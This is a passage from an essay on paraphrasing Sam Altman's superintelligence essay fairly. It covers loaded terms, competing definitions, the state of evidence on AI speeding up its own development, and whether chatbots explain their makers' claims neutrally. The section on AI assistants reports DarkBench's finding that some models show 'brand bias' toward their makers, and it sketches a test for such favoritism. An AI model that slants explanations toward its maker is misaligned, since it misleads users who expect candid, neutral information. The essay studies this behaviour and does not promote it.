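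The fifth step has to consider the evidence at two dates, because evidence from 2026 can't show what Altman had reason to believe in 2025. When he wrote the essay, there was little public evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. METR's November 2026 estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is better evidence, but it relied on Anthropic's data and measured a different company from Altman's. Mowshowitz wrote in reply to the essay that everyone agreed superintelligence did not exist yet. Nobody had tested whether AI development could be stopped.

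In the essay, Altman calls his company "a superintelligence research company", so when he tells the public that superintelligence is close, he also tells investors that the company is close to its goal. His remark about weirdness reassures people who might want to slow that work down. Mowshowitz reads much of the essay as a message of "don't regulate me". This is his interpretation, and Altman later asked for limits on AI, so a news story should state Altman's financial interest as a fact and leave his motive open.

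Altman could see unreleased models in 2025, but outsiders don't know how much those models influenced his opening line. He hasn't said what evidence would make him withdraw it. It is also unclear whether the speedup will compound.

### Three paraphrases

A literal paraphrase of the two sentences replaces each term with its dictionary meaning:

> Sam Altman says AI has begun to advance from human ability to far beyond it, and nobody can now stop it. He says people will soon build a machine much smarter than anyone alive, although life still feels oddly normal.

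This translation keeps the force of the original and lets readers see why it attracted attention. But translating a metaphor literally always requires guessing what it stands for, and this version makes the claim more definite than Altman did. The phrase "from human ability" comes from Bostrom's definition of takeoff, which doesn't fit Altman's own description of AI in 2025.

A cautious paraphrase might be:

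> Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI is trying to build AI far smarter than people, wrote in June 2025 that this goal was close and that progress toward it had become hard to stop. He gave no date and no way to test the claim. AI tools were already helping researchers, but there was little public evidence that they were speeding up AI progress as a whole.

The paraphrase adds the date, Altman's stake and the state of the evidence, but it also weakens what he wrote. "Hard to stop" is milder than "past the event horizon", and the remark about weirdness is gone. If he was right, this version would make an important warning sound like routine corporate optimism. A cautious paraphrase can also mislead, so the exact quotation should appear next to it.

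A dismissive paraphrase is much shorter:

> The head of an AI company says that AI is about to change everything.

This reminds readers of Altman's interest but drops everything else. It would fit almost any speech by a technology executive, and nobody could check it. It also makes the speaker's motive seem like an answer to the claim.

The linguist Emily Bender makes the best argument for a dismissive reading. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, meant to attract funders and cover several unrelated problems. People still use it for technologies as different as chess programs, translation software and protein models, and the shared name suggests that one technology can do everything. Her point is useful at the third step, where a reader who sees "AI is improving itself" should ask which system is improving and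 at what.

However, readers can't tell from the origin of a name whether a claim that uses it is true. The grouping is also less artificial than it used to be, because a single language model can now translate, write software and work on proofs. A claim about the progress of such models therefore refers to one kind of technology.

### Replacing one loaded word with another

A translator who replaces "singularity" may choose an equally loaded term. A headline that AI has reached a "tipping point" adds a threshold that Altman did not claim, since he described a smooth curve. "Breakthrough" suggests a new result, and he did not announce one in his essay. "Hype" means that a claim is exaggerated, so a reporter who uses the word needs evidence of exaggeration.

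Even people who set out to write plainly use loaded imagery. Here & Now introduced its plain-English guide by writing that AI jargon was expanding as fast as "the armies of rogue bots". Newcomers who wanted to know what an agent is would first have read a phrase suggesting that it might belong to an army.

Sinha argues that such terms "actively distort our cognitive understanding" of computer systems, misdirecting public concern and derailing policy. This claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because experiments on readers have found much smaller and less consistent effects. But a translator still has reason to avoid a word that makes an unsupported claim, even if it has little effect on how readers understand the system.

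In *Tech Words Mean Anything (and Nothing)* (2026), Andrew Glassner suggests mentally replacing "AGI" with "bopperousness" when it appears outside a technical paper. Brockman's statement then becomes "Welcome to the bopperousness era", which tells the listener about as much as the original because Brockman hadn't defined AGI. But if someone wrote that GPT-5 scored 57% for bopperousness and listed the ten abilities behind the score, the sentence would still be informative. The test therefore detects missing definitions and isn't an argument against the term itself. It works just as well on a reporter's own paraphrase.

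### Asking an AI assistant

Many people now ask a chatbot what a statement means, and some reporters do too. The AP's revised rules let its journalists use AI for translation, document summaries and headlines if a journalist reviews all the output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain Altman's essay gets the explanation from a product made by Altman's company.

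OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how their models should treat the company's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to pursue goals of their own, including earning revenue for OpenAI, and asks them to take an objective point of view. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets Claude weigh legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behavior could cause Anthropic. Otherwise, Claude should give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, and should judge Anthropic as candidly as it would anyone else.

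Anthropic's exception could cause trouble, since an unflattering explanation of something Amodei said might also hurt the company's reputation. But the constitution asks Claude, for example, to help with a critical news story about Anthropic as it would with any other, so Anthropic evidently doesn't want the exception to cover honest criticism.

These documents show how the companies intend their models to behave, but not whether they do. *DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) tested 14 models for several manipulative habits and found that some showed "brand bias", or favoring the products of the company that made them. However, a model that is biased when recommending its maker's chatbot could still be fair when explaining forecasts by its maker's chief executive, or the reverse.

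A single answer can't show whether a model is biased, as an example in Mowshowitz's annotation illustrates. The economist Robin Hanson had asked why scientists' wages hadn't doubled or tripled if AI had made them two or three times more productive, as Altman reported. Mowshowitz jokingly passed the question to o3-pro, an OpenAI model, and listed several replies, such as that wages lag years behind a change in technology. The replies defended Altman's claim, but they were also ordinary economics that a neutral expert might have given.

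To test whether ChatGPT favors OpenAI, researchers could take one sentence about AI progress, attribute it to Altman in some requests and to Musk in others, and count the doubts raised in each answer. They would need to repeat each request many times, because chatbots give different answers to the same question. Suppose ChatGPT's answers raise an average of three doubts about Altman's version and five about Musk's. The gap might reflect bias, or Musk's missed forecasts might justify the extra doubts. Giving Claude the same requests would help separate the two explanations. If Claude's answers average four doubts about Altman's version and five about Musk's, ChatGPT's gap is one doubt larger, and favoritism toward OpenAI could explain the difference.

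Even an unbiased assistant can make the same mistake as ABC News, which in July 2026 added its own definition of "singularity" to Altman's remark. It may also judge a new claim by old evidence if it doesn't search for recent sources. Rather than asking "What does this mean?", readers would do better to ask for every definition that fits the speaker's exact words, what someone would observe under each one, and the source and date of any evidence. They can also give the same request to a rival company's assistant. Even if both assistants choose the same definition, the reader still has to check whether the speaker ever gave it.
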